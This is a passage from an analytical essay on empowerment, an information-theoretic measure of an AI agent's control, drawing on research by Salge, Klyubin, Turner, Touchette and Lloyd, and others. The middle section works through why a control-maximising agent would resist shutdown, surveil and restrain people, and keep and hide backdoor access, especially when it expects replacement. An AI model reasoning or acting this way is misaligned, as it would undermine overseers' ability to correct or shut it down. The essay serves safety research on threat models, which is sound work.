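| Open space, row only | 2 | 5 | 2.32 |

The original demonstration used a 10 × 10 maze and five steps. Salge and colleagues report values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 reachable cells from the worst positions and 46 from the best.

Empowerment has no built-in level at which an agent has enough. Each extra bit requires twice as many outcomes, but each on/off machine that the agent can control and observe doubles the number of outcomes. An agent that can switch ten machines on or off in one step, and see the state of all ten, can bring about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different readings and has 10 bits of empowerment. An eleventh machine would add another full bit, as much as the first one did. If the agent could see only four of the ten machines, it would have 4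 bits, and access to the other six displays would add as much empowerment as six new machines.

### What a sensor adds

Switching back from the row sensor to the full one raises the agent's empowerment from 1.58 to 2.32 bits even though its actuators are unchanged, so better sensing counts as more control by this measure.

Klyubin and colleagues had explored the same effect with a box in the middle of a grid, and Salge and colleagues describe the results. When the agent could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was the same everywhere, as if the box weren't there. When it could also see the box, empowerment was higher nearby, because two routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places and the agent could now tell these outcomes apart. A fixed box was only an obstacle, and it lowered empowerment around it by the same amount whether or not the agent could see it.

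A sensor for something an agent can't affect may still raise the agent's empowerment if it shows what the agent's actions will do. Suppose the wires between the buttons and the lamp are swapped half the time. An agent that can't tell whether they are swapped sees each colour half the time whichever button it presses, so its empowerment is zero. If a sensor shows how the wires are connected, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit in either case. Klyubin and colleagues prove that knowing more about its present situation never lowers an agent's average empowerment.

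An agent that maximised empowerment would value a camera feed only if the feed showed the effects of the agent's actions or helped the agent predict them. Information about other people would be worthless to the agent unless it served one of those purposes.

### Three hypotheses and an aversion to death

Salge and colleagues set out three hypotheses behind the research. The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that act as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no more specific goal. The evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation tends to increase an organism's empowerment. Adaptation would favour sensors and actuators that work well together and remove ones that don't, such as the eyes of fish that live in permanent darkness. The AI hypothesis is that maximising empowerment makes an artificial agent behave in ways that are useful for a range of goals.

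Salge and colleagues acknowledge that neither their chapter nor the wider literature makes a conclusive case for any of the three hypotheses, and that the hypotheses may be too general to test until someone applies them to a specific situation. They don't suggest that animals actually calculate empowerment. The AI hypothesis also has a clear exception when the goal state offers few options, as when a robot's job is to wait in a corner, because an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out such a state.

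Empowerment is zero, its lowest possible value, when nothing the agent does makes a difference it can perceive. Salge and colleagues treat this as equivalent to the agent's death. An agent that prefers states with high empowerment will therefore avoid death if it can, even without a separate goal of survival. An AI agent's empowerment would be zero if it were shut down or lost all its actuators or all its sensors. The conclusion that an empowerment-maximising agent would avoid shutdown is firmer than the one Turner and colleagues reached, because it doesn't depend on which goals are common. But it applies only to such agents, and the behavioural hypothesis leaves open whether any animal fears death for this reason.

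How strongly such an agent would pursue control also depends on how it uses the measure. In the simplest method, the agent picks the action whose possible resulting states have the highest average empowerment. An agent in a corner will therefore move away from the walls. In open space, every nearby cell has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, so the agent has no reason to go further, even if a movable box lies just outside its range. Salge and colleagues point out that this method doesn't necessarily maximise anything over the long run, and that in a maze the agent will settle at the first local peak it reaches. It would stop because it couldn't detect anything better, and a longer horizon might make it move again.

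### Why exact calculation is hard

With five actions, there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, which is 3,125 for five steps, nearly ten million for ten and about 95 trillion for twenty. If chance plays a part, counting outcomes isn't enough, because different sequences may lead to overlapping results. The standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts by giving every sequence the same probability. It then raises the probability of sequences whose results stand out from the average result, lowers the others, and repeats until the answer stops changing.

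Empowerment can be infinite when quantities are continuous. If an agent could set a dial to any real number and read it back without error, a single reading could hold unlimited information. Researchers therefore have to assume some noise and some limit on the strength of the actions, and these assumptions can affect which states rank highest. Salge and colleagues describe calculations for a pendulum in which a higher limit on action strength reversed the ranking of some states.

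Real sensors add to the difficulty. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that estimating mutual information between variables with so many dimensions is hard even when we know exactly how the environment works.

### How variational estimates work

A variational estimate replaces the exact calculation with a guessing game. A second model, usually a neural network, sees the final sensor reading s′ and guesses which actions led to it. If q(a | s′) is the probability it gives to the actions the agent really took, then

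I(A; S′) ≥ average of log₂ [q(a | s′) / p(a)]

The right-hand side is the estimate. It falls short of the true value by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct and guessed probabilities of the actions given the reading. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match.

The faulty lamp shows how this works. Its true mutual information is 0.53 bits when the agent presses both buttons equally often. A guesser that ignores the lamp and always gives each button 50 per cent yields an estimate of zero. One that gives 90 per cent to the button matching the lamp's colour is correct, and its estimate is

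0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 bits

An overconfident guesser that assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the matching button yields an estimate of only 0.32 bits. Training the guesser to raise the estimate therefore also makes its guesses more accurate.

This still gives the mutual information only for the agent's current way of choosing actions, and empowerment also requires a search for the best way. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made the approach practical for larger problems. According to *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), their method alternates between improving the guesser and improving the distribution of actions.

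*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) formally distinguishes mutual information from channel capacity. For a fixed action distribution, the best possible guesser gives the mutual information under that distribution. Reaching the channel capacity requires maximising over the action distribution as well.

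### The choice of horizon

Turner objects in his thesis that the choice of n is arbitrary. The measure also doesn't include the agent's discount factor, and the only reading it uses is the one after step n.

An agent's measured control can depend on whether the horizon is an odd or even number of steps. Suppose an agent must move at every step between a hall and one of two side rooms, each with a single door that leads back to the hall. If it starts in the hall, it will be in a room of its choice after any odd number of steps, which gives it 1 bit of control. After any even number, it will be back in the hall, which gives it 0 bits. The value keeps alternating between 1 and 0 however far the horizon is extended.

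Turner also shows that two states can have the same empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control. For example, two buildings might each have two rooms on the first floor and two on the second. In one building, each first-floor room has a staircase to only one upper room, so the agent's first choice also decides its second. In the other, the agent can reach either upper room from either lower one. In both buildings the agent can reach two rooms after one step and two after two steps, and if it then stays upstairs, its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But the first building has two possible routes and the second has four, so an agent that wanted to visit one particular room on each floor might be unable to do so in the first.

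Turner suggests that measuring the agent's control over its whole path, instead of only its final state, might fix this. The buildings would then score 1 bit and 2 bits. He still prefers POWER, which is useful for predicting an agent with unknown goals. It is less useful for describing an agent that wants only control, since using it would mean attributing to the agent a range of other goals it doesn't have.

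With a very long horizon, an agent's empowerment can be the same everywhere, which leaves it no reason to prefer one place to another. In a 10 × 10 maze, for example, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is always log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the agent's sensor records every action it has taken, because every sequence of actions then produces a different reading. Such an agent could gain more empowerment only by acquiring more sensors or actuators, and it would try to do so only if its model of the world included ways of getting them.

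### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment?

So far, empowerment has been an objective that somebody chooses to give an agent. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment, and so seeks power intrinsically as well as instrumentally. If they were right, a very capable agent could come to seek control as an end even if nobody intended it.

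Hayashi and Takahashi's ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each one according to the agent's experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. They work with a variant called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They write π* for the optimal policy and ζ for the agent's prediction of what it will do. They add a penalty to the agent's objective for the divergence between the two, written D(π* ‖ ζ). Setting the weight on this penalty to zero gives the original Self-AIXI.

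They then treat ζ as the guesser in a variational estimate, which gives

variational empowerment = mutual information − D(π* ‖ ζ)

As the agent learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, and that AIXI therefore maximises empowerment.

When the divergence reaches zero, the estimate equals the mutual information, but the mutual information may still be low. If the agent is rewarded whenever the lamp with perfect wiring shines red, its optimal policy is to press the red button every time. Once the agent has learned to predict this, the divergence is zero and the estimate is exact. The mutual information is also zero because the agent's action never varies, although the channel has a capacity of 1 bit. Pressing the red button nine times in ten would raise the mutual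 information to 0.47 bits, still less than half the capacity.

Hayashi and Takahashi define empowerment as a maximum over action distributions, but in their derivation they replace the maximising distribution with the optimal policy. That policy maximises reward, and they don't show that it also maximises mutual information.

Another difficulty is that this formulation treats the agent's later state as the result of its actions, but defines that state as the agent's full history, which includes the actions themselves. Each sequence of actions then leaves a different record, as with the sensor that records everything. If the same actions are always available, the capacity is the same in every state, and the agent can reach it by acting completely at random. An agent that maximised this quantity would have no reason to seek out places that gave it more influence.

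Even with a better definition of the result, high mutual information between present actions and their effects wouldn't show that an agent seeks empowerment. Leibfried and colleagues note that seeking high mutual information is not necessarily the same as seeking highly empowered states. An agent in the corner of the grid can achieve the full 1.58 bits available there by spreading its choices evenly over the three possible results. To seek empowerment, it would have to move to a place where more bits are available.

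Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate intrinsic power-seeking with an agent that can enter a region with many options or one with few, where both offer the same short-term reward. They say that a purely reward-driven agent might be indifferent, while an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer more options. This is true of an agent that already seeks empowerment, but it doesn't show that a reward maximiser would start to seek it. A reward maximiser with a long horizon might also choose the region with many options, but its reason would be instrumental, because it could find more reward there later.

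Some researchers connect empowerment with curiosity, describing both as part of a drive to reduce uncertainty. Salge and colleagues distinguish the two. If an agent has many options but knows little about its environment, seeking empowerment gives it no reason to learn more, while curiosity would lead it to explore.

The paper reports no experiments. It also assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and that the true environment is among those it considers from the start, so even if the proof worked, it would have little bearing on present-day systems. The paper's warning does apply to agents that have empowerment in their objective. Leibfried and colleagues build such agents by adding an empowerment term to the ordinary reward, with a separate weight on each. When the designer sets the weight on empowerment above zero, the agent has a reason to seek control that doesn't depend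 on any reward it expects to gain from it.

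## Why a control-maximising agent would build surveillance and hidden access

An agent that seeks empowerment wants its actions to have as many different effects that it can sense as possible. People reduce its control when they undo its changes, and they can remove its access altogether. Control theory, the study of how to steer machines and processes, gives minimum amounts of sensing that an agent needs to cope with such interference. These results apply to any regulator, including a thermostat, but applying them to surveillance and backdoors (hidden access to a system for possible later use) is an inference. The examples of technicians, lamps and hidden routes are invented to show what follows from the definition of empowerment.

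### How much an agent has to sense

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, formulated the law of requisite variety, which limits how well a regulator can hold an outcome steady. Suppose any of eight faults can strike a server and an agent has two possible repairs. Suppose also that the same repair, applied to eight different faults, would leave the server in eight different conditions. However cleverly the agent matches repairs to faults, at least 8/2 = 4 conditions remain possible. In bits, the law is

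variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

which here gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits. To return the server to the same condition every time, the agent needs eight repairs.

The agent also needs to know which fault has occurred. Repairs chosen at random would only add to the disorder, so repairs help only to the extent that they depend on the fault. If the agent had all eight repairs but its sensor could only place a fault in one of two groups of four, at least 2 bits of variety would remain. In an easier environment, where one repair dealt equally well with four of the faults and another with the other four, two repairs and one bit of sensing would be enough.

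Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a value on the sensing itself. They compare an open-loop controller, which acts without looking at the system, with a closed-loop controller, which looks first. Their bound is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

Here ΔH is the amount by which the controller reduces the system's entropy, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction it could achieve without observing the system. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state, X, and the controller's state, C, after the observation. Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore reduce the entropy by at most one extra bit.

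In their example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, flipping the system without reading it leaves them equally likely. A controller that reads the state first can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0. It has used one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. A controller that could set the system to 0 from either state wouldn't need to read it. A controller can therefore use force in place of information, which matters when the disturbance is a person.

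Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, works through the same example with an unreliable sensor. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, like the faulty lamp, the controller removes only 0.53 bits of entropy. Adding sensors helps less when they overlap, so a second camera on the same corridor may add almost nothing. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that a series of correlated measurements can't reduce entropy by more than the same number of independent ones.

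The bound covers a single control step. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes how Delvenne and Sandberg later broadened the analysis to other measures of a controller's performance. Another result, often called the data-rate theorem, concerns systems that drift further from their target at every step unless something corrects them. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, write such a system as

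Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ

where X is the deviation from the target, Z is a random disturbance and U is the correction. If a = 4, a deviation of 1 becomes 4 after one step and 16 after two. At each step the controller receives one of M possible messages about where X lies.

Suppose the controller knows that X is within a distance C of the target, and that no disturbance is larger than B. One step multiplies the range by four, a message with M options divides it by M, and the disturbance adds up to B, so the new maximum distance is (4/M)C + B. With four options this is C + B, so the error can keep growing, while with five the maximum settles at 5B. With messages of fixed size, the controller therefore needs five options, or log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per step. If the messages can vary in length, the limit is an average of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Kostina and colleagues prove that the same number of options is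 enough even when disturbances are occasionally enormous. Their controller checks from time to time whether X has left the expected range and, if it has, widens the search until it finds X.

These theorems give minimum requirements, and the minimum can be low. Kostina and colleagues note that many realistic systems have a value of a between 1 and 2, so one bit per step is enough to keep them stable. The requirement rises with the number of unstable parts. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* adds up the logarithms of their growth rates and compares the total with what the channel can carry. Ten independent errors that each double at every step would need at least ten bits per step. An agent that takes over more machines may therefore have more to monitor to keep what it has. People don't behave like linear equations, so we can't use the formula to calculate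 how much sensing an agent would need to manage an office.

### Watching people and restraining them

Take the perfectly wired lamp again, with one button for red and one for green. A technician sometimes reverses the setting before the agent reads the lamp, on 11 per cent of occasions and in no pattern the agent can detect. The uncertainty about whether the technician will step in is

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 = 0.5 bits

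The technician reduces the agent's control from 1 bit to 0.5 bits. The agent could still have a reliable effect by repeating itself in a suitable code, but would need about two presses for each reliable bit.

The agent can recover the other half bit by watching the technician. If it can see in advance that the technician will reverse the setting, it presses the opposite button and gets the colour it chose. It can also recover the half bit by keeping the technician away from the lamp. Doing both recovers no more than doing either one, so watching people and restraining them are substitutes.

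| What the agent does | Share of settings reversed | Control (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 0.50 |
| Watches the technician on half of the days | 11% | 0.75 (average) |
| Watches the technician every day | 11% | 1.00 |
| Prevents most reversals | 1% | 0.92 |
| Prevents all reversals | 0% | 1.00 |
| Prevents all reversals and watches every day | 0% | 1.00 |

Touchette and Lloyd proved a more general result that fits both methods. They treat outside influences as noise and show that a system is perfectly controllable only if its final state doesn't depend on the noise, given the starting state and the control action. They also show that noise can't reduce a controller's control by more than the noise's entropy. The technician's behaviour has an entropy of 0.5 bits, and the agent loses exactly that much control. Their theorems aren't about people, but they suggest that watching someone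 is worth no more to such an agent than the uncertainty that person adds to the effects of its actions, so it would gain nothing by watching someone whose behaviour is fully predictable.

Unpredictable people reduce the agent's control, whether or not they are hostile. A technician who always reversed the lamp would leave the agent's control intact, because it could press the other button. One who reversed the lamp at random half the time would reduce that control to zero. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore have a reason to make people predictable, by keeping them to a routine, persuading them or locking the door. It would also have a reason to keep helpful people around, because someone who reliably does what it asks serves as an actuator, and removing that person would lower its empowerment.

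Learning about the technician afterwards would raise the agent's score just as much as advance warning. If the agent reads the lamp together with a record of the technician's actions, it can work out which button it pressed, and the mutual information is the full 1 bit. The lamp would still show the wrong colour 11 per cent of the time, so an agent that wanted a red lamp would need the warning in advance. Empowerment counts effects that the agent can trace to its actions, whether or not someone else would say it got its way, so an agent with this objective would value logs and recordings as well as live feeds.

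If watching and restraining are substitutes, taking away only one of them could push the agent towards the other. If an organisation cut off the agent's cameras to protect privacy, the agent's control would fall to 0.5 bits. It could then gain half a bit by keeping the technician out, which it had no need to do while it could watch. Its choice of method would depend on the resources each required. In offices and computer networks, watching often takes fewer resources and is less conspicuous, but the objective itself doesn't favour the gentler method.

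### Why unused access counts

Salge and colleagues open their introduction to empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not to own one. Most people would say yes to owning one, even if they have no plans to open a bottle. The researchers treat this as a preference for being prepared, which they try to measure with empowerment. A control-maximising agent can therefore value access even if it never uses it.

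Suppose the agent has a remote route to the lamp, and the route has a 50 per cent chance of still working when the agent might want it. Half the time the agent can choose between two colours, and otherwise the lamp stays dark, so the route is worth 0.5 bits. With three independent routes of this kind, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5³ = 0.125, so the agent has 0.875 bits. The two spare routes add 0.375 bits even if the agent has never used them, though a person who found them might take them for leftovers.

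Each spare route adds less than the one before. The second adds 0.25 bits, the third 0.125 and the fourth about 0.06, while a first route to a different lamp would add 0.5. If both took the same effort, an empowerment-maximising agent would choose access to a new system over another spare. It would build up spares mainly where new systems were hard to reach. These gains also depend on the routes failing independently. If a single event, such as replacing a server, would close all three routes at once, together they provide only 0.5 bits.

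The agent would also have a reason to check that its routes still work. If a failed route left the lamp green, the agent could no longer tell the failure from a choice of green, and a single route would provide only 0.32 bits.

The agent would hide its access routes because hidden routes are more likely to survive, even if it had no wish to deceive. If people leave a hidden route in place half the time but remove nine in ten of the routes they know about, one route is worth 0.5 bits hidden and 0.1 bits disclosed. Three routes are worth 0.875 bits hidden and 0.27 bits disclosed.

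An agent that maximises control would instead report its access if reporting helped it keep that access. Suppose the organisation usually approves reported access, so that reported routes survive 90 per cent of the time. Disclosure then gives 0.9 bits against 0.5 for concealment, so the agent would report everything. People would know what access it had, but only because they let it keep most of that access. A rule that rewarded reporting and still removed unnecessary access would need a reward other than control, and a pure control-maximiser wouldn't value such a reward.

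### Access that leads to more access

Some kinds of access, such as the right to assign permissions, help an agent gain others. *Interface-bound agents #2*, an exploratory blog post by billjackson7, proposes the "recursive privilege escalation hypothesis" that an arbitrarily intelligent agent with few sensors and actuators will generally be able to gain more of them, then use these to gain more still. The post divides the agent's interface into sensors, an input channel, an output channel and actuators. Improving a sensor requires a physical change, such as installing cameras or persuading a person to install them. Improving the input channel means extracting more information from existing readings, for example by recovering sound from small vibrations in a video.

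The author says that he is new to control theory and that the post's details are untrustworthy. The post also offers no evidence that the process would keep going. The hypothesis concerns what an agent could do, so it doesn't show that any agent would want to do it. A control-maximising objective would supply the motive, because the agent would gain whenever it widened the interface in a way that gave it new effects or let it see more of them. Some AI agents have taken access that nobody gave them, but this doesn't show that they did it for this reason or that one gain led to the next without limit.

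The mathematics gives some reason to doubt that cleverness alone would be enough. Touchette and Lloyd's bound limits the improvement in control to one bit per bit of information, however well the controller uses it. billjackson7 also notes that in a linear system, better control signals let an agent reach the available states more efficiently, but reaching new states requires different actuators. In non-linear systems, which include most computer networks, better control signals can make new states available. Whether an agent can use its access to gain more therefore depends on how the system is built, and above all on whether the agent's initial permissions include any that can create further permissions.

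### Short horizons, costs and the risk of discovery

An agent doesn't count benefits that arrive after its planning horizon. Suppose it needs three steps to gain access to a second lamp and a fourth to switch it on. The lamp adds to the agent's calculated empowerment only if the agent looks at least four steps ahead. Limiting the horizon therefore removes the incentive for long projects such as installing sensors or preparing spare routes.

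A short planning horizon doesn't remove the incentive to take what is already within reach. An agent that looks one step ahead would still accept a new permission if a single action gave it something it could use at once. It could also accumulate a great deal of control through small steps, provided each one immediately raised its empowerment. A short horizon protects people best when the agent would have to go through a period with no benefit to gain access.

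Access also takes resources to get and keep. Camera feeds need storage and processing, and an agent can't use the time it spends maintaining routes for other things. The standard formula for empowerment leaves most of this out. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) compare several measures of what a system gains from its own organisation, including empowerment, and observe that they concentrate on the benefits of information without explicitly addressing the energy it requires. Unless the designer adds a penalty for using resources to the objective, an empowerment-maximising agent will take energy, money or effort into account only where spending them reduces its later control.

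The risk of discovery does reduce later control, so even a pure control-maximiser would care about it. Suppose the agent has 10 bits of permitted control and could add a hidden route worth 1 bit. If people discover the route, which happens with probability q, they take away all its access. The agent gains on average only if

(1 − q) × 11 > 10

which means that q must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If it had only 1 bit of permitted control, it would accept any risk below 50 per cent. An agent with a lot to lose would be more cautious about small additions.

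This caution depends on the agent expecting to keep what it has. If it expects people to shut it down at the end of the week, and its horizon extends beyond that, it will lose its 10 bits whether or not anyone finds the hidden route. A route that would survive the shutdown is then worth having even at a high risk of discovery, and is worth much more than 1 bit if the agent could use it to regain the 10 bits. Monitoring an agent closely makes hidden access less attractive to it, but planning to replace it makes hidden access more attractive, and real organisations will usually do both.

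### An agent that controls only its own memory

The most serious objection is that an agent of this kind might not care about the outside world. Suppose it can write any pattern of 1,000 bits to a block of its own memory and read the pattern back. Its actions then have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ distinguishable results, which gives it 1,000 bits of empowerment. To get the same amount from lamps, it would need to control and see a thousand of them, with no technicians, and the lamps would be slower, less reliable and harder to reach than its memory.

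Such a loop could also give the agent all the empowerment it can have. Empowerment can't exceed the amount of information in the agent's commands. An agent that can send one of 1,024 possible commands has at most 10 bits of empowerment. If its memory records which command it sent, it already has all 10 bits, and external lamps, cameras and backdoors would add nothing. Under this objective, the ideal control-maximiser might be a program that fills a file with random numbers, reads them back and doesn't interfere with anyone.

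A designer can block this by leaving the agent's memory out of the sensor readings that count. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as control over the environment, with examples such as money in a bank account or the sugar around a bacterium. The boundary between agent and environment is reasonably clear for a robot but much less clear for a software agent, since a file may be private notes, a shared document or the settings of a machine that other people use. The definition works with any boundary, so whether the agent takes an interest in people depends partly on where somebody drew it. A control-maximising objective that arose by accident in training might not have a clear boundary.

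One reply is that the loop still runs on a physical machine, which needs hardware, energy and protection, so the agent would have to care about the world after all. Physics supports the point about energy only weakly. Touchette and Lloyd rely on Landauer's principle, which holds that operations that destroy information, such as overwriting old data, must give off heat. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) also gives a lower limit on the heat a controller gives off, which depends on the flow of information between the controller and the system it controls. But the theoretical minimum at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so a loop that overwrote a trillion bits a second would need at least three billionths of a watt. Real computers use far more, but a steady supply from an ordinary socket would be enough, and that gives the agent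 no reason to seize power stations.

There is a stronger case that the agent would seek hardware if it can enlarge the loop. A second block of memory would double its empowerment, provided it could also send enough different commands to fill that block in the time available. The agent would then want more processors and storage without limit and would compete with people for them, though it would have little interest in cameras for their own sake. More memory is useless to the agent if its designers have fixed the number of commands it can send.

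Protection is the strongest part of the reply. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will wipe the machine within the agent's horizon, the agent expects to lose 50 of its 1,000 bits, five times what it could gain from ten lamps. It would have a reason to find out who might wipe the machine, and to stop them or keep a copy elsewhere. It would therefore have reason to seek surveillance and hidden access, but as instrumental goals. This makes it like the paperclip maker, except that its terminal goal concerns its own memory, and the usual objections to instrumental convergence apply. For example, if watching people would draw their attention to a machine they had forgotten about, the agent would do better to stay quiet.

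Further protection of a loop of fixed size would also gain the agent less and less as the risk fell. Cutting the chance of loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent saves 40 bits, cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent saves 9, and the next tenfold reduction saves 0.9. If precautions reduced later control at all, the agent would eventually stop adding them. The data-rate theorem suggests that it might not need to sense much either, because a machine in a locked room has few disturbances that grow quickly. An agent that counted only effects on the outside world would have no such stopping point, since each new system it could control and observe would be worth as much as the last. The reply therefore works against a memory-bound agent with a long horizon and an accurate model of the computer it runs on. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead, or whose model of the world doesn't include that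 computer, would have no reason to protect it.

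## Experiments with simulated agents that maximise control

Since 2005, researchers have studied simulated agents whose only objective is empowerment. None of these agents could meet this objective just by writing to its own memory, because the designers chose which sensor readings counted and nearly always chose something outside the agent's memory, such as its position. Most of the agents moved to whichever situation one action away had the most empowerment.

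### Mazes, poles and evolving sensors

The earliest studies, with the 10 × 10 maze and the movable box, mapped how much empowerment an agent would have in each position. An agent following these maps would head for well-connected cells, and for a box that it could both push and see. In the maze, cells with high five-step empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to every other cell, so an agent that looked only five steps ahead could find places that were central to the whole maze. In their review, Salge and colleagues warn that this link fails when something important, such as a box, is too far away to reach in the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

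Klyubin and colleagues later tested an agent that used empowerment to choose its actions. It controlled a cart on a track with a pole hinged to the top, a standard exercise in which the designer usually rewards the program for keeping the pole upright. This agent received no such reward. It could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and only the pole's angle, divided into 101 bins, counted towards its empowerment. At each step it chose the push that led to the most empowerment over the next ten pushes, and it kept the pole balanced.

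An upright pole can still fall either way, so ten pushes can leave it at many different angles. Once it leans past a critical angle, no sequence of pushes can stop it falling, and the agent's empowerment drops to zero. Empowerment is up to 0.07 bits higher than for an upright pole when the pole leans slightly but is swinging back towards vertical, but the agent can't reach that state by its own pushes. Maximising empowerment wouldn't help someone who wanted the pole to drop to the right, but Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with an upright pole could easily drop it if asked, while an agent with a fallen pole couldn't raise it again.

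That agent had an exact model of the cart, but Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) used a statistical method to learn how a pendulum behaves. Empowerment calculated from the learned model was enough to control the pendulum without a task reward. According to the review by Salge and colleagues, the calculations took so long that the researchers had to run them in advance, which made the method impractical for robots.

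Klyubin and colleagues also asked which sensors would give an agent the most control. They placed an agent on an infinite grid with a signal source at its centre. The agent could move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points within a 21 × 21 square around it, and reported which point received the strongest signal. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the best designs at random and keeps the improvements, to look for the layout with the most four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each sampling point. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were blobs of points that showed roughly where the agent was relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, they were arcs that showed only the direction of the source.

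Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an agent acquiring sensors, but the search program changed the sensor, not the agent. When the researchers fixed the sensor and searched for actuators instead, very different designs did equally well. They explain that an agent can make up for an awkward set of moves by choosing freely among its actions, but has to take information from the world in whatever form it comes. They expect energy and mechanical demands to narrow the range of designs in real animals.

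Another of their experiments used a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog lying on a desk. It tilted its head at random every two seconds while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. From time to time the researchers put a book there. They then searched for a simple two-state memory that would raise the robot's empowerment. When knowing whether the book was there made a real difference to empowerment, the search tended to find a memory that was almost as useful as that knowledge. The researchers hadn't programmed in anything about the book. The robot couldn't move the book, but the book's presence changed how tilting the head affected the sensor reading.

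### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) went further by letting agents alter their world, which was made of blocks and loosely based on the game Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions, including moving and picking up, placing or destroying a block, and could carry one block at a time. It valued a situation by how many different positions it could reach in 15 actions. There are about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length, so the program sampled 1,000 at random and counted the different positions they led to.

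The researchers compared agents with three different bodies in a world of 3 × 3 × 8 blocks, with earth filling the lowest five layers. Each agent took 1,000 actions. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down first, then used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent dug out the centre of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. It often left the corners standing, since clearing them would have meant leaving the centre. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it could not have climbed out of a hole. The bottom of a hole still counted as a place it could reach, since the measure ignores whether the agent could come back.

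Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each body would have had in the others' worlds. The climber and the flyer each built a world that suited its own body better than the other's. No second agent was present, so neither reduced another agent's options. But the result suggests how an agent could do so without any interest in other agents, by arranging a shared place to suit its own body.

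In another world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the ground. Lava killed any agent next to it, and a dead agent's moves had no effect. The agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the lava and crossed. It compared only situations one action away and had no plan to build a bridge. Each step seems to have increased its options enough to be chosen for that reason alone, presumably because an agent holding a block could reach the far side within its horizon of 15 actions.

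The last world had lava that spread every five turns. In about 50 trials, no agent died. The agents took little notice of the lava at first, because it cut off very few positions, and reacted once it threatened more of them. Most often an agent put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it, and some of these agents then did nothing more. Others dug a hole, covered it and excavated tunnels without breaking through the ceiling. Some stopped the flow with dams and trenches. The tunnellers ended up with more options than the agents that stood on blocks. All the agents had the same objective and starting position, and only random sampling made them behave differently, so their objective was not enough to predict whether an agent would dig tunnels or stand still on a block.

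Sampling also made the agents favour positions they could reach by several routes, although nobody had designed them to. An exact calculation counts each position once, however many routes lead to it. With 1,000 random samples, the program has about a 63 per cent chance of finding a position that one sequence in 1,000 reaches, and about an 86 per cent chance if two in 1,000 reach it. Salge and colleagues point out that positions with several routes are harder to lose, because another route may still work if something blocks the first.

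### Related objectives

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a similar idea from physics, causal entropic forces, in which a force pushes a system towards states that leave a greater variety of future paths open. In their review, Salge and colleagues describe this as a simpler relative of empowerment. Their main criticism is that its physical basis is the maximum entropy production principle, which nobody has derived from more basic physics. This is a problem for the claim that nature works this way, but it matters less for AI, since a programmer could give an agent the same objective whether or not physics requires it.

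Later work on occupying future action-state paths no longer appeals to physics and rewards an agent for the variety of actions it takes and states it passes through. As with the roulette wheel, variety isn't control. An agent that pressed two disconnected buttons at random, beside a lamp that changed colour at random, would produce two bits of variety at each step but have no empowerment. The objective also rewards an agent for using its options, while a control-maximising agent only needs to have them. Lively behaviour from agents with this objective is therefore weak evidence about what a control-maximising agent would do.

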